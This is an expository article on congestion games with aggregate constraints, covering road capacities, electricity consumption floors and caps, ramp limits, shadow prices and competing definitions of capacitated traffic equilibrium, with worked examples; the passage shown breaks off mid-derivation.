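# Congestion games with aggregate constraints: arc capacities, consumption limits and ramp limits

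## Congestion games and limits on total use

A congestion game is a game-theoretic model in which players share a set of resources, and the cost of each resource depends on the players' total use of it. The resources can be roads, channels in a communication network, or the hours of a day in which households draw electricity from one grid. Players try to minimize their own cost, but using a resource makes it slower or more expensive for the others. A driver's delay depends on how many other cars are on the road, not on which cars they are.

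Transport researchers worked with such models from the 1950s on, and game theorists took them up later. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described what are now called congestion games and proved that each has at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player randomises or can gain by changing strategy alone.

In many applications the total use of a resource also has a limit. A road can carry only so many cars an hour, and a grid can supply only so much power. Such a limit makes players more dependent on each other than congestion does, because the options open to one player depend on what the others have already taken.

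### Players, resources and loads

Wan, Jacquot and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players*, write the model in a form that fits both traffic and electricity. There are players i = 1, ..., I and resources t = 1, ..., T. Player i chooses a vector x_i = (x_{i,1}, ..., x_{i,T}), where x_{i,t} is the amount of resource t that this player uses. The choice has to lie in a set S_i, which holds everything player i could do if nobody else existed. Adding up over the players gives the aggregate load of each resource, X_t = Σ_i x_{i,t}, and the vector of all loads is X = (X_1, ..., X_T). A unit of resource t costs c_t(X_t), and this cost never falls as the load rises. Player i then bears the cost

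f_i(x_i, X) = Σ_t x_{i,t} c_t(X_t) − u_i(x_i).

The sum is the player's disutility from using congested resources. The term u_i is a private benefit that depends only on the player's own choice. It is zero for a driver who cares only about travel time. Wan and colleagues mention two other common forms. In one, the player has a preferred choice y_i and loses utility by departing from it, so u_i(x_i) = −ω_i‖x_i − y_i‖², where the weight ω_i measures how much the preference matters. In the other, u_i(x_i) = ω_i log(1 + Σ_t x_{i,t}), which grows with total consumption, so the player also decides how much to use and will accept more congestion if the extra use is worth it.

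The motivating case in *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (Jacquot and Wan, 2019) is a household that can divide a quantity E_i of flexible energy use, such as laundry or charging a car, between the peak and off-peak periods. The two periods are the resources, P and O. The set S_i contains all nonnegative pairs with x_{i,P} + x_{i,O} = E_i, and the unit costs c_P(X_P) and c_O(X_O) depend on the total consumption of all households in each period. The same formulas describe haulage firms that each divide E_i lorries between two roads connecting the same towns. On a larger network, where a route runs over several stretches of road, the resources are the individual stretches, called arcs. S_i then contains the arc loads that bring the player's traffic from origin to destination, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its arcs.

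Unlike a commuter, who takes one route, a household can spread its consumption over many hours. The theory therefore includes three types of player.

- An atomic unsplittable player is one of finitely many and must put the whole demand on a single choice. Rosenthal's players are of this type.
- An atomic splittable player is also one of finitely many but may divide the demand over several resources, as the haulage firm does.
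- A nonatomic player is one of a continuum, too small to affect any load. The aggregate load is then an integral over the population instead of a sum.

The nonatomic model suits rush-hour traffic because the population of drivers can split between routes, even though a single driver cannot. It also suits an operator who wants to predict the behaviour of about thirty million French households. Jacquot and Wan point out that, for practical and privacy reasons, such an operator cannot learn E_i for every home, but may well know how it varies across the population.

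### Equilibrium when the total has no limit

With finitely many players the standard notion of stability is Nash equilibrium: no player i can lower f_i by changing x_i while the others keep their choices. A player who considers using a little more of resource t takes into account that this raises the load. If the functions are smooth, the marginal cost is

c_t(X_t) + x_{i,t} c_t′(X_t) − ∂u_i/∂x_{i,t}.

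The middle term is the cost that a player's extra unit adds to the player's own other units. It matters for a firm with a thousand lorries on a road, because each added lorry slows the others. For a nonatomic player the term vanishes, leaving the current unit cost minus the marginal private benefit.

Dropping the middle term turns Nash equilibrium into Wardrop equilibrium, named after the transport researcher John Wardrop, where no player has a better choice at the current loads X*. Wardrop's 1952 version, for road traffic, requires that "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal" and that no unused route would be quicker. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace the idea to Kohl in 1841 and Knight in 1924.

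A two-road example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou illustrates these notions. One unit of traffic travels from one town to another. Road 1 is short but narrow and has cost X_1 when its load is X_1. Road 2 is long and wide and always has cost 1. Suppose the drivers are nonatomic. As long as X_1 is below 1, anybody on road 2 could lower their cost by switching. So everyone ends up on road 1, and the total cost is 1. A planner would send half the traffic each way, for a total cost of ½·½ + ½·1 = ¾. Drivers don't settle on that split themselves, because each ignores the delay they cause the others.

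If n firms each control 1/n of the same traffic and can split it between the two roads, firm i minimises x_{i,1} X_1 + (1/n − x_{i,1}). Setting the derivative to zero gives X_1 + x_{i,1} = 1. By symmetry, every firm sends 1/(n + 1) over road 1, so the load there is n/(n + 1). A single firm puts ½ on road 1, which is the planner's solution. Two firms put ⅔ there and ten firms put 10/11, and the load approaches the Wardrop value of 1 as n grows. If the firms cannot split their traffic, either all n or all but one use road 1 in equilibrium, because the last firm's delay is 1 on either road.

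There is a way to find the Wardrop equilibrium without following drivers from road to road. In 1956 Martin Beckmann and two co-authors, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten, showed that the equilibrium loads minimise the function

Φ(X) = Σ_t ∫₀^{X_t} c_t(s) ds

over all loads that meet the demand. The reason is simple enough. Shift a small amount δ of traffic from road 1 to road 2, and Φ changes by about δ(c_2(X_2) − c_1(X_1)), which is what the drivers who moved gain or lose. If no shift lowers Φ, no driver wants to move. In the example, Φ = X_1²/2 + (1 − X_1). Its derivative, X_1 − 1, is negative until X_1 reaches 1, so the minimum lies at X_1 = 1, as found above. Such a function is a potential. It differs from the total cost Σ_t X_t c_t(X_t), whose derivative contains the harm done to others as well. Correa and colleagues note that for road traffic the construction needs only continuous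 costs that do not fall with load, and that it guarantees an equilibrium, with a unique total travel time, which standard methods compute efficiently.

Potentials are convenient, but many games have none. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, study the charging of electric vehicles and the choice of routes in a city. In both, the Wardrop conditions are the gradient of a single function, and the Nash conditions are not. Most of the theory therefore relies on a more general tool, the variational inequality: find a feasible point x* such that

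F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

Here F is the vector of all players' marginal costs, with the own-load term for Nash equilibrium and without it for Wardrop equilibrium. For road traffic the condition reduces to Σ_t c_t(X_t*)(X_t − X_t*) ≥ 0, which means that no other routing has a lower total cost when each road's cost is held at its equilibrium level. The planner's split in the two-road example, (½, ½), fails this test because the road costs are then (½, 1), and at those costs moving everyone to road 1 changes the total cost by ½·½ − 1·½ = −¼. At loads (1, 0) both roads cost 1, so every routing has the same total cost and the condition holds. If each player's cost is convex in that player's own choice, and each S_i is convex, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the equilibria.

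### A limit on the load

An aggregate constraint requires that X ∈ A, where A is a set of permitted loads, usually convex. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) gives a fairly typical example, which combines bounds m_t ≤ X_t ≤ M_t on each load with bounds a_t ≤ X_{t+1} − X_t ≤ b_t on its change from one time slot to the next. A profile of choices is now feasible if every x_i lies in S_i and the resulting loads lie in A.

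Players also have limits of their own, which belong in S_i. For example, a car charger has a maximum power that does not depend on what the neighbours do. The transformer at the end of the street also has a maximum, but it applies to the total power drawn by all the cars plugged in there, so whether one more car may charge at full power depends on how many others are already charging.

An aggregate constraint also differs from a delay that grows continuously with load, however steeply. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) calls such a delay soft congestion, and uses hard congestion for a capacity that nobody may exceed, such as the number of parking spaces or landing slots. Traffic modellers have often tried to use only soft congestion, and Correa and colleagues list the criticisms of this approach. If the travel time is finite at every load, the model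 allows any number of cars on any road. Modellers can let the travel time go to infinity as the load approaches capacity, but David Boyce and co-workers found in 1981 that this produces unrealistically long journeys and odd detours.

Correa and colleagues add an example in which replacing a capacity limit with a steep delay gives nearly the right loads but the wrong total travel time. Two units of traffic share two roads. Road 1 takes one hour and has capacity 1; road 2 takes two hours and has no limit. Under the hard limit, one unit takes each road and the total is 3 hours. Now replace the limit with an extra delay of ε/(1 − X_1) on road 1, where ε is small and positive. Drivers move onto road 1 until it also takes two hours, which happens at X_1 = 1 − ε, so the total is 4 hours. As ε shrinks, the loads approach (1, 1), but the total stays at 4 because the artificial delay still adds an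 hour to each trip on road 1.

That hour is nevertheless a useful quantity. It is the gap between what road 1 costs and what it would have to cost for drivers to stop pressing onto it of their own accord. Economists call such a gap the shadow price of the constraint. With a capacity M_t on each road, one can minimise Beckmann's Φ subject to X_t ≤ M_t, and the resulting loads are an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium of the game in which road t costs

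c_t(X_t) + λ_t, with λ_t ≥ 0 and λ_t(M_t − X_t) = 0.

The last condition makes the shadow price λ_t zero wherever use is below the limit. Correa and colleagues credit the observation to Donald Hearn (1980). If an authority charges λ_t as a toll, players keep within the limit by their own choices. If road 1 in Pigou's example has capacity ½, the loads become (½, ½), the travel times are ½ and 1, and a toll of ½ on road 1 makes drivers indifferent between the two roads. Unlike a delay, a toll is money that someone receives, so it adds nothing to total travel time.

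### Joint changes and changes made alone

Su and colleagues show that without the toll, the same example has no Wardrop equilibrium. At loads (½, ½), the cost is 1 on road 2 and ½ on road 1. Road 1 is full, but a single driver is negligible, so one driver switching from road 2 does not change the load or break the limit. The same is true for every driver on road 2, and if they all switch, road 1 carries twice the permitted traffic. Jacquot and Wan state the problem in general terms. When everyone else's choices are fixed, the constraint never restricts an individual nonatomic player. If the loads are already in A, the player may choose anything in S_i, and if they are outside A, no choice by that player can bring them into A.

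When there are finitely many players, each affects the loads, so the aggregate constraint A restricts their choices. Without A, the feasible profiles form the product S_1 × ... × S_I, and any joint change from x* to x consists of individual changes that each player could have made alone. Stability against individual changes is then equivalent to stability against joint changes, in the sense of the variational inequality. Adding the individual inequalities gives the joint one, and holding everyone else fixed in the joint inequality gives back the one for player i. Jacquot and Wan stress that this equivalence depends entirely on the product structure, which an aggregate constraint generally destroys.

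Suppose two households may together use at most 10 kilowatt-hours in a cheap hour. Household 1 uses 6 and household 2 uses 4. Moving a kilowatt-hour to a later time costs household 1 one cent and household 2 five cents. If household 1 gave up one kilowatt-hour and household 2 took it, the load would stay at 10 and together they would save four cents. Neither household can gain by acting alone, because household 2 would raise the load to 11 and household 1 would lose a cent. Changes that are feasible separately can also be infeasible together. If both households use 4, either can add 2, but if both do, the load is 12.

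The individual inequalities thus no longer add up to the joint one, because neither includes the swap. Paccagnan and colleagues show that, with convex costs and constraints, it is still true that no single player has a profitable change at a solution of the joint inequality. More states can withstand individual changes than solve the joint inequality, and in some of them, according to Jacquot and Wan, a joint change would make every player better off. A definition of equilibrium under an aggregate constraint therefore has to specify which changes are allowed.

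## Where capacities, consumption limits and ramp limits come from, and what each does

The form of a limit determines which changes it rules out. A road's capacity prevents more users from joining when the road is full, while a minimum load on a power grid prevents too many consumers from leaving. A ramp limit constrains the loads in two hours jointly. All these limits are linear inequalities in the loads, but they have different physical causes and can lead to very different bills for the players.

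### Road capacities

A capacity on an arc a has the form X_a ≤ M_a, where M_a is the largest number of vehicles that can pass along the arc in the period under study, usually an hour. The number that pass can differ from the number that arrive. In an example from LibreTexts' *Route Choice*, 2,100 cars reach a road within an hour and 2,000 leave it, so 100 are still on it when the hour ends.

Many traffic models leave the inequality out and rely on a delay formula. The most common one in practice, according to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads. In its usual form the travel time is

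t_a(X_a) = t_a⁰ (1 + 0.15 (X_a/M_a)⁴),

where t_a⁰ is the time on an empty road. The capacity appears here, but only as a scale. At capacity the trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road. At twice the capacity it takes 3.4 times as long, although no road carries twice its capacity. Correa and colleagues report the objection that travel times in this overloaded range have no real meaning. They also quote Hearn's complaint that the predicted flow on some roads is far from what a traffic engineer knows it should be.

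A delay that goes to infinity near capacity leads to the long detours that Boyce found. It also has a numerical drawback, which Torbjörn Larsson and Michael Patriksson pointed out in 1995. In the earlier example of two roads that take one and two hours, suppose road 1 has an extra delay of ε/(1 − X_1) hours. With ε = 0.001, the equilibrium load is 0.999 and the extra delay is one hour. If a computer program overshoots that load by 0.0005, or about 0.05%, the extra delay doubles to two hours.

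With an explicit capacity, the modeller can keep a gentle delay formula for flows below the limit and add one number per road. Correa and colleagues contrast this with elaborate cost functions, which are difficult to calibrate. They add that engineers can use the shadow prices from the capacitated model to correct the delay formula where it is wrong. In *Equilibrium Characterizations of Solutions to Side Constrained Asymmetric Traffic Assignment Models*, Larsson and Patriksson consider elaborate cost functions well suited to interactions between vehicles on different roads and to turning priorities at junctions, but not to restrictions such as joint capacities.

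The delay formula has a reasonable defence. *Transportation Network Analysis* interprets a "flow" above capacity as demand, the number of vehicles that want to use the road. The excess forms a queue, and the formula approximates the delay in that queue. On this view, a load above capacity is not a mistake, and a proper treatment of capacity needs a dynamic model, which follows the queues through time. But if loads represent demand, they can no longer be compared with traffic counts. A static model also sends cars on to the next road when in reality they are still waiting at the bottleneck.

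*Modeling the residual queue and queue-dependent capacity* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches on a small network where 1,200 vehicles an hour choose between two routes, one of which has a bottleneck that can pass 600. The ordinary delay formula puts 676 vehicles on the bottleneck, with a travel time of 0.435 hours. A fixed capacity holds the load at 600. Equilibrium then requires an extra delay of 0.058 hours, or about three and a half minutes, which is the shadow price of the capacity measured in time. Even 600 may be too high, because road detectors show that less traffic gets through a congested road than its physical maximum. Fu and colleagues therefore let the queue reduce the capacity. In their model, 573 vehicles pass in the hour and 54 remain in the queue.

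Whether drivers really lose those three and a half minutes depends on what keeps the other cars off the road. Prashker and Toledo (2004), in *A Gradient Projection Algorithm for Side-constrained Traffic Assignment*, assume that a queue forms when the load reaches capacity, and they relate the delay in it closely to the shadow price. If so, the lost time is real, and in the two-road example the total of 4 hours under the steep delay would be correct and the total of 3 hours under the hard limit too low. The lower total would be correct only if a toll or an access rule kept cars away without making them wait. The case for explicit capacities is therefore stronger for loads than for travel times, since a capacity alone doesn't determine how drivers get a place on the road.

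Paccagnan and colleagues mention that an authority may cap the number of cars in a street or neighbourhood to reduce noise or pollution, regardless of how many the road can carry. They simulated such a cap with 60 drivers on part of the road network of Oldenburg, Germany. Without a cap, 10% of the drivers used one road and queued there for 7.28 minutes. With a cap of 3%, the queueing time on that road fell to 1.42 minutes, but it rose visibly along the alternative route.

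A planner can also start from the desired loads and look for tolls that produce them, as in *Traffic management through link tolls* (1997). More than one set of tolls may work, which lets the planner pursue a secondary goal. Constraints can also add information about the actual traffic to an existing model, as Larsson and Patriksson explain in *Side Constrained Traffic Equilibrium Models*. In that case the inequality describes something the modeller knows, and nobody has to enforce it.

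### Limits over a region or behind a shared transformer

A limit can cover several roads at once. If R is the set of roads leading into a neighbourhood, the constraint

Σ_{a∈R} X_a ≤ M_R

limits the number of cars that enter, whichever way they come. It has a single shadow price, so the same charge applies on every road in R, including one that is half empty. With a separate capacity on each road, only the full roads would carry a charge.

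In electricity the typical shared limit is that of a transformer or a local substation. A transformer heats up as it carries more power, and its rating indicates how much it can carry without damage. If N is the group of households it serves, the limit in time slot t is

Σ_{i∈N} x_{i,t} ≤ M_{N,t}.

This limit applies to the group's load, not to the city's total load X_t. One can still write it as an aggregate constraint by treating "six o'clock behind transformer 4" and "six o'clock behind transformer 5" as two resources, neither of which households on other streets can use. The price of electricity then depends on the sum of the loads behind all the transformers, so the resources no longer have separate costs. But the shadow price is local, so two households in the same city may face different charges in the same hour because only one of them is behind a transformer at capacity.

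### Minimum and maximum load in a time slot

In each time slot t, total consumption across the grid must satisfy m_t ≤ X_t ≤ M_t. The maximum comes from the power lines or the power stations. For example, Wan and colleagues allow a total of at most 1,400 units in any hour when they simulate the charging of 2,000 electric cars.

Grid operators often enforce a maximum by command. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) compares the rules of eleven American utilities and grid operators for very large customers, most of them data centres. The Californian operator, CAISO, requires these customers to be able to cut consumption at any hour. The Long Island Power Authority has an emergency rule for when the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, falls below 59.5. A large customer must then cut its demand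 within 0.3 seconds, by at least 17% of its maximum demand or half of what it was using, whichever is less.

A minimum load can arise because supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and many thermal power stations cannot run steadily below a certain output. Shutting one down for a few hours and restarting it is slow and expensive. On a night with low demand, or a windy afternoon with plenty of solar power, the grid operator may therefore prefer consumers to use more electricity.

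The players in these games usually control only part of the demand, such as the charging of cars. Let d_t be all other demand, and suppose the power stations can produce between G_min and G_max. The condition G_min ≤ d_t + X_t ≤ G_max then gives

m_t = G_min − d_t and M_t = G_max − d_t.

If the power stations cannot go below 30 units and other demand is 26, the flexible consumers must together use at least 4 units. The limits on these consumers change from hour to hour even though the stations stay the same.

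### Ramp limits

Ramp limits, a_t ≤ X_{t+1} − X_t ≤ b_t, arise because generators take time to change their output. *EasyRider* (2026), on power swings in data centres that train AI models, gives a ramp rate of 10 to 20 megawatts a minute for a fast gas turbine, which needs several minutes to go from idle to full output. If total load changes faster than the generators can follow, grid voltage or frequency rises or falls, which can damage equipment. These ramp rates used to be sufficient because total load changed slowly.

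Other demand again matters, and so does solar power. Let d_t now stand for other demand minus solar output. If the generators can raise their output by at most r between two slots, flexible consumption may rise by at most

b_t = r − (d_{t+1} − d_t).

When the sun sets, d rises quickly, and b_t can become negative, in which case flexible consumers have to reduce their use. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by CAISO in which other sources have to supply an additional 13,000 megawatts within about three hours as solar output declines. That is an average of roughly 70 megawatts a minute.

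Loads also need a limit on how fast they fall. Zahedi and colleagues recount that in July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to switch to backup generation. The grid's frequency overshot and voltages rose. According to *EasyRider*, the Texas grid operator has found that a simultaneous loss of 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts of such load could destabilise the state's whole grid.

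Several American utilities and operators now have explicit ramp limits for large customers. In the comparison by Zahedi and colleagues, Duke Energy allows 10 megawatts a minute, and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, allows 30. Four others, including CAISO and the Long Island Power Authority, allow 20. These limits apply to each facility, so in the model they belong in the individual set S_i, not in A. They don't guarantee a limit on the total. Five data centres that each add 20 megawatts a minute together add 100, which is more than the average Californian evening ramp. Individual limits can also be needlessly strict, because they stop a facility from ramping up quickly even when another is ramping down and the total is unharmed. An aggregate limit would permit this.

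The effect of a ramp limit also depends on the length of the slot. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) limits the hourly change in a data centre's load to 20% of its capacity, or 200 megawatts for a centre of 1,000. A limit of 20 megawatts a minute would allow 1,200 megawatts in an hour, so in a model with hourly slots it would never restrict that centre. An hourly limit doesn't prevent rapid swings within the hour. MISO therefore adds a second rule that limits the change in a customer's load to 10 megawatts in any five seconds.

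### From the last slot back to the first

Wan and colleagues also limit the difference between the two ends of the day. Their 24 slots run from ten in the evening to nine the next evening, and they require

−50 ≤ X_24 − X_1 ≤ 50.

The constraint is meant to produce a charging plan that can repeat every day. The last slot of one day is next to the first slot of the following day, so the constraint is a ramp limit across the day boundary. Ramp limits within the day aren't enough, because if the load may rise by 50 in each of 23 steps, it can end the day 1,150 above where it began and would then have to drop by that amount within an hour. Wan and colleagues impose only the boundary limit and the hourly maximum in their simulation, so the load may jump between other neighbouring hours.

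### Three limits that produce the same loads

To compare the limits, suppose many small consumers must together use 10 units of electricity across two time slots. If the loads are X_1 and X_2, the price is X_1 in slot 1 and X_2 + 6 in slot 2. Without limits, consumers move to the cheaper slot until the prices are equal. Solving X_1 = X_2 + 6 and X_1 + X_2 = 10 gives loads of (8, 2) and a price of 8 in both slots.

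A cap X_1 ≤ 6, a floor X_2 ≥ 4 and a ramp limit X_1 − X_2 ≤ 2 would each, on its own, move the loads to (6, 4), because the total is fixed at 10. The prices are then 6 in slot 1 and 10 in slot 2, so everyone in slot 2 would like to move to slot 1. A system of charges has to close this gap of 4.

The cap restricts only the load in slot 1, so its shadow price is a charge there. The charge must be 4 to raise what consumers pay in slot 1 from 6 to 10, the same as in slot 2. The floor requires more use of slot 2 only, so its shadow price is a subsidy there. A subsidy of 4 lowers what consumers pay in slot 2 from 10 to 6, the same as in slot 1. In the ramp limit, X_1 has a plus sign and X_2 a minus sign, so the shadow price μ is a charge in slot 1 and a rebate in slot 2. Consumers pay the same in both slots when 6 + μ = 10 − μ, which gives μ = 2 and a payment of 8.

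| Limit | Charge in slot 1 | Charge in slot 2 | Consumers pay per unit | Net sum collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, X_1 ≤ 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Floor, X_2 ≥ 4 | 0 | −4 | 6 | −16 |
| Ramp limit, X_1 − X_2 ≤ 2 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 4 |

The electricity costs 6·6 + 4·10 = 76 in all three cases, but consumers pay 100 under the cap, 60 under the floor and 80 under the ramp limit. The operator's net receipts equal the shadow price times the limit, with a minus sign for the floor. They are 4·6 = 24 under the cap, −4·4 = −16 under the floor and 2·2 = 4 under the ramp limit. A ramp limit of zero, which would force the two loads to be equal, would yield no net receipts, however high its shadow price.

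Consumers here cannot choose how much to use in total, so only the difference between the two charges affects their behaviour, and that difference is 4 under each limit. If consumers can choose their total, the three limits no longer have the same effect. Suppose they want 18 − p units in total when they pay p per unit. Without limits, they still use 10 units at a price of 8.

- Under the cap the loads are (6, 3) and consumers pay 9, so total use falls to 9.
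- Under the floor the loads are (7, 4) and consumers pay 7, so total use rises to 11.
- Under the ramp limit the loads are (6, 4) and consumers pay 8, so total use remains 10.

The total stays exactly the same under the ramp limit only because the two prices rise equally fast with load. But the other two effects go in the expected direction. A cap blocks entry to a slot and makes the slot more expensive, while a floor blocks exit and has to make staying attractive. Under a ramp limit, another unit in slot 2 makes room for another unit in slot 1. Consumers in slot 2 receive the rebate for making that room, and consumers in slot 1 pay the charge for using it.

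With more than two slots, ramp limits can spread these effects across the day. Suppose consumers place 12 units in three slots with prices X_1 + 6, X_2 + 6 and X_3. Without limits, the loads are (2, 2, 8) and all prices are 8. If the load may rise by at most 1 from each slot to the next, the loads become (3, 4, 5) and the prices become 9, 10 and 5. The shadow price is 1 for the step into slot 2 and 3 for the step into slot 3. Each shadow price is charged in the later slot and rebated in the earlier one. Consumers get 1 back in slot 1 and a net 2 back in slot 2, and pay 3 extra in slot 3, so the price after charges and rebates is again 8 in every slot.

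Only the step from slot 2 to slot 3 was too large before, but the load in slot 1 also has to rise, because otherwise the load in slot 2 could not be high enough. Something similar can happen among power stations. *Hidden Economic Consequences of Adapting to Fast Ramping Datacenter Loads* (2026) warns that slower and more expensive generators may have to start before a data centre's load arrives, and that a model which treats each hour separately can be misleading about which plants must run.

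An operator can enforce a cap without prices by turning late arrivals away, as happens at a full car park. That won't work for a floor, because somebody would have to stop consumers from leaving. Under a ramp limit, whether a slot is full also depends on the load in other slots. In the two-slot example, slot 1 has room for a seventh unit if slot 2 holds 5 units, but not if slot 2 holds 4.

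## What equilibrium means when a road is full

Wardrop's principle requires all routes in use to take equally long, and capacities can make this impossible. Harks, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities*, give an example with two trains. Passengers set out at one o'clock for the same town, and each train can hold half of them. One train arrives at 4:30 and the other at 6:00. Everyone prefers the earlier train, but half of the passengers have to take the later one. The timetable is fixed, so dividing the passengers differently would not make the travel times equal. On a road the delay varies with the load, but the road may fill up before the times become equal, as in Pigou's example with a capacity of ½, where the travel times on the two roads are ½ and 1.

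A definition of equilibrium under capacities must therefore allow used routes to differ in cost and specify when a traveller on the slower route has no alternative. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (Graf and Harks, 2022) quotes Patrice Marcotte, Sang Nguyen and Alexandre Schoeb as calling this "a nontrivial task", and the number of competing definitions supports their view.

### Full routes

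The definition that Correa and colleagues use goes back to Jorgensen (1963) and to Larsson and Patriksson (1995). Let h_p be the flow on route p, and let c_p(h) be the cost of that route at the current loads. A route is saturated if at least one of its arcs is at capacity, and unsaturated otherwise. A capacitated user equilibrium is a flow that respects all capacities and satisfies

c_p(h) ≤ c_q(h) whenever h_p > 0 and q is an unsaturated route with the same origin and destination.

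Without capacities, no route is ever saturated, so the condition reduces to Wardrop's. With capacities, let L be the highest cost among the routes in use between two given places. Every route between those places with a lower cost must be saturated, and every route with a higher cost must be empty. In the train example, L is five hours, and the three-and-a-half-hour journey is shorter but full.

### Drivers who block their own way

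Marcotte, Nguyen and Schoeb objected that this definition accepts some artificial states, in which drivers block the shorter route they would prefer. Graf and Harks explain the problem with one road that leads into two parallel ones. Suppose the first road is a bridge that is exactly full, and the roads beyond it take 10 and 30 minutes. Both routes cross the bridge, so both are saturated, which leaves no unsaturated route to compare them with. The definition therefore allows all drivers to take the 30-minute road while the 10-minute road is empty. But drivers who switched to the faster road would add no traffic to the bridge, because they already cross it.

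Michael Smith proposed a definition in 1984 that avoids this. When an amount ε of traffic moves from route p to route q, the new flow is h(ε, p, q), and the move is possible if this flow respects the capacities. A flow is an equilibrium if no possible move leaves the drivers who make it better off. On the bridge, drivers can move to the 10-minute road, so the artificial state is no longer an equilibrium.

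But Smith's test allows groups of any size, and large groups would have to coordinate. This matters when traffic on one road delays traffic on another. Suppose road 1 always takes 10 minutes. Road 2 takes 8 minutes plus up to 4 more, in proportion to the traffic on road 1, because drivers on road 2 have to give way at a junction. If everyone uses road 1, road 2 takes 12 minutes and no single driver wants to switch. If everyone switched at once, road 2 would take 8 minutes, but drivers who don't know each other can hardly arrange that. Smith also showed that when the travel time on one road depends on traffic on others, his equilibrium may not exist, even if travel times are continuous and monotonic.

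David Bernstein and Tony Smith (a different Smith) restricted the test to small groups in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs* (1994). Their paper was about costs that jump, such as a toll that rises in steps with traffic. A capacity fits in as a cost that jumps to infinity. Let ĉ_a(X_a) equal c_a(X_a) as long as X_a ≤ M_a, and infinity above that, and let ĉ_q be the sum of these costs along route q. A Bernstein–Smith equilibrium satisfies

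c_p(h) ≤ lim inf ĉ_q(h(ε, p, q)) as ε falls to 0

for every route p in use and every other route q between the same places. The right-hand side is the lowest cost that a group moving to q could expect as the group becomes smaller and smaller. If any group at all would push an arc over its capacity, that cost is infinite and the condition holds automatically.

Su and colleagues give a simpler version for ordinary road costs. A cheaper route q is closed to drivers on route p only if q contains a full arc that p does not. The bridge is on both routes, so it closes neither route to drivers on the other, and everyone has to take the 10-minute road. Every Bernstein–Smith equilibrium is also a capacitated user equilibrium, but the bridge example shows that the reverse is false. The names vary between papers, and Su and colleagues use "capacitated user equilibrium" for the small-group definition.

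### One shared road and many equilibria

The small-group test removes the artificial states, but it can still leave many equilibria. In an example by Correa and colleagues, two pairs of towns share an arc of capacity 2. Two units of traffic travel between each pair, and every traveller can use either the shared arc or a separate road with no capacity limit. Let v and w be the flows that the left-hand and right-hand pairs send over the shared arc. The feasible flows are all v, w ≥ 0 with v + w ≤ 2.

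The left-hand travellers need the same time on either route. For the right-hand travellers, the route over the shared arc is quicker if w is below 1 and slower if w is above 1. This gives two groups of equilibria:

- w = 1, with v anywhere from 0 to 1. Both routes then take the right-hand travellers equally long.
- v + w = 2, with w below 1. Right-hand travellers on the separate road would like to switch, but the shared arc is full.

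Nothing else is an equilibrium, because right-hand travellers leave for the separate road if w is above 1, and move onto the shared arc if w is below 1 and the arc has room.

Plotted with v on the horizontal axis and w on the vertical, the equilibria form a bent line from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then down to (2, 0). The set is therefore not convex. The point (1, ½) is halfway between the equilibria (0, 1) and (2, 0), but it is not an equilibrium, because the shared arc has room for another half unit and right-hand travellers would take it.

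The equilibria also differ in total travel time. The example works, for instance, if the left-hand travellers need one hour on either route, while the right-hand travellers need w hours over the shared arc and one hour on the separate road. The total is then

2 + w·w + (2 − w)·1 = 4 − w(1 − w).

This is 4 hours at w = 1 and at w = 0, but 3¾ hours at v = 1½ and w = ½. In the faster equilibrium, left-hand travellers happen to take up just enough of the shared arc to keep congestion down for the right-hand travellers who still get through. Minimising Beckmann's function Φ over the feasible flows would select w = 1, which is not the fastest equilibrium.

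All these flows are also Bernstein–Smith equilibria. At (2, 0) the left-hand travellers fill the shared arc but gain nothing from using it. If a few of them left, the first right-hand travellers to replace them would save almost an hour. But no small group on a single route can make this exchange alone, because it requires two groups on different routes to move together.

### Drivers who may be turned away

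Under both definitions, travellers who cannot use a full road never try to. *A Strategic Flow Model of Traffic Assignment in Static Capacitated Networks* (Marcotte, Nguyen and Schoeb, 2004) drops this assumption. In its model, travellers choose a strategy in advance instead of a route. *A Strategic Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Capacitated Networks* (Zimmermann, Frejinger and Marcotte, 2018) describes a strategy as a ranking of the outgoing roads at each junction. A traveller who finds the first choice full takes the next one, so travellers do not know which route they will end up on when they choose a strategy.

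If x_s is the number of travellers with strategy s, the vector x determines the probability of getting onto each road. The expected cost C_s(x) is the average cost of the routes to which the strategy can lead, weighted by their probabilities. In a strategic equilibrium every traveller has a strategy with the lowest expected cost, or equivalently

Σ_s C_s(x)(y_s − x_s) ≥ 0 for every feasible y.

Suppose all passengers in the train example try the early train first and can still catch the late one if they fail. Each then has an even chance of either train and an expected journey of 4¼ hours, which is shorter than the 5 hours it takes to go straight to the late train. Actual journey times still differ, but everyone has the same expected time, so Wardrop's principle holds again for expected journey times.

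The model gives different loads when a failed attempt costs time. Suppose four units of traffic can take a main road in 60 minutes. A short cut takes 30 minutes but admits only one unit, and drivers who are too late for it need 80 minutes in all. Harks and colleagues describe the admission rule as random, with a probability that rises with the capacity and falls with the number of people who want to get in. So if x units try the short cut, and x is above 1, let each driver succeed with probability 1/x. The expected time is

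30/x + 80(1 − 1/x) = 80 − 50/x,

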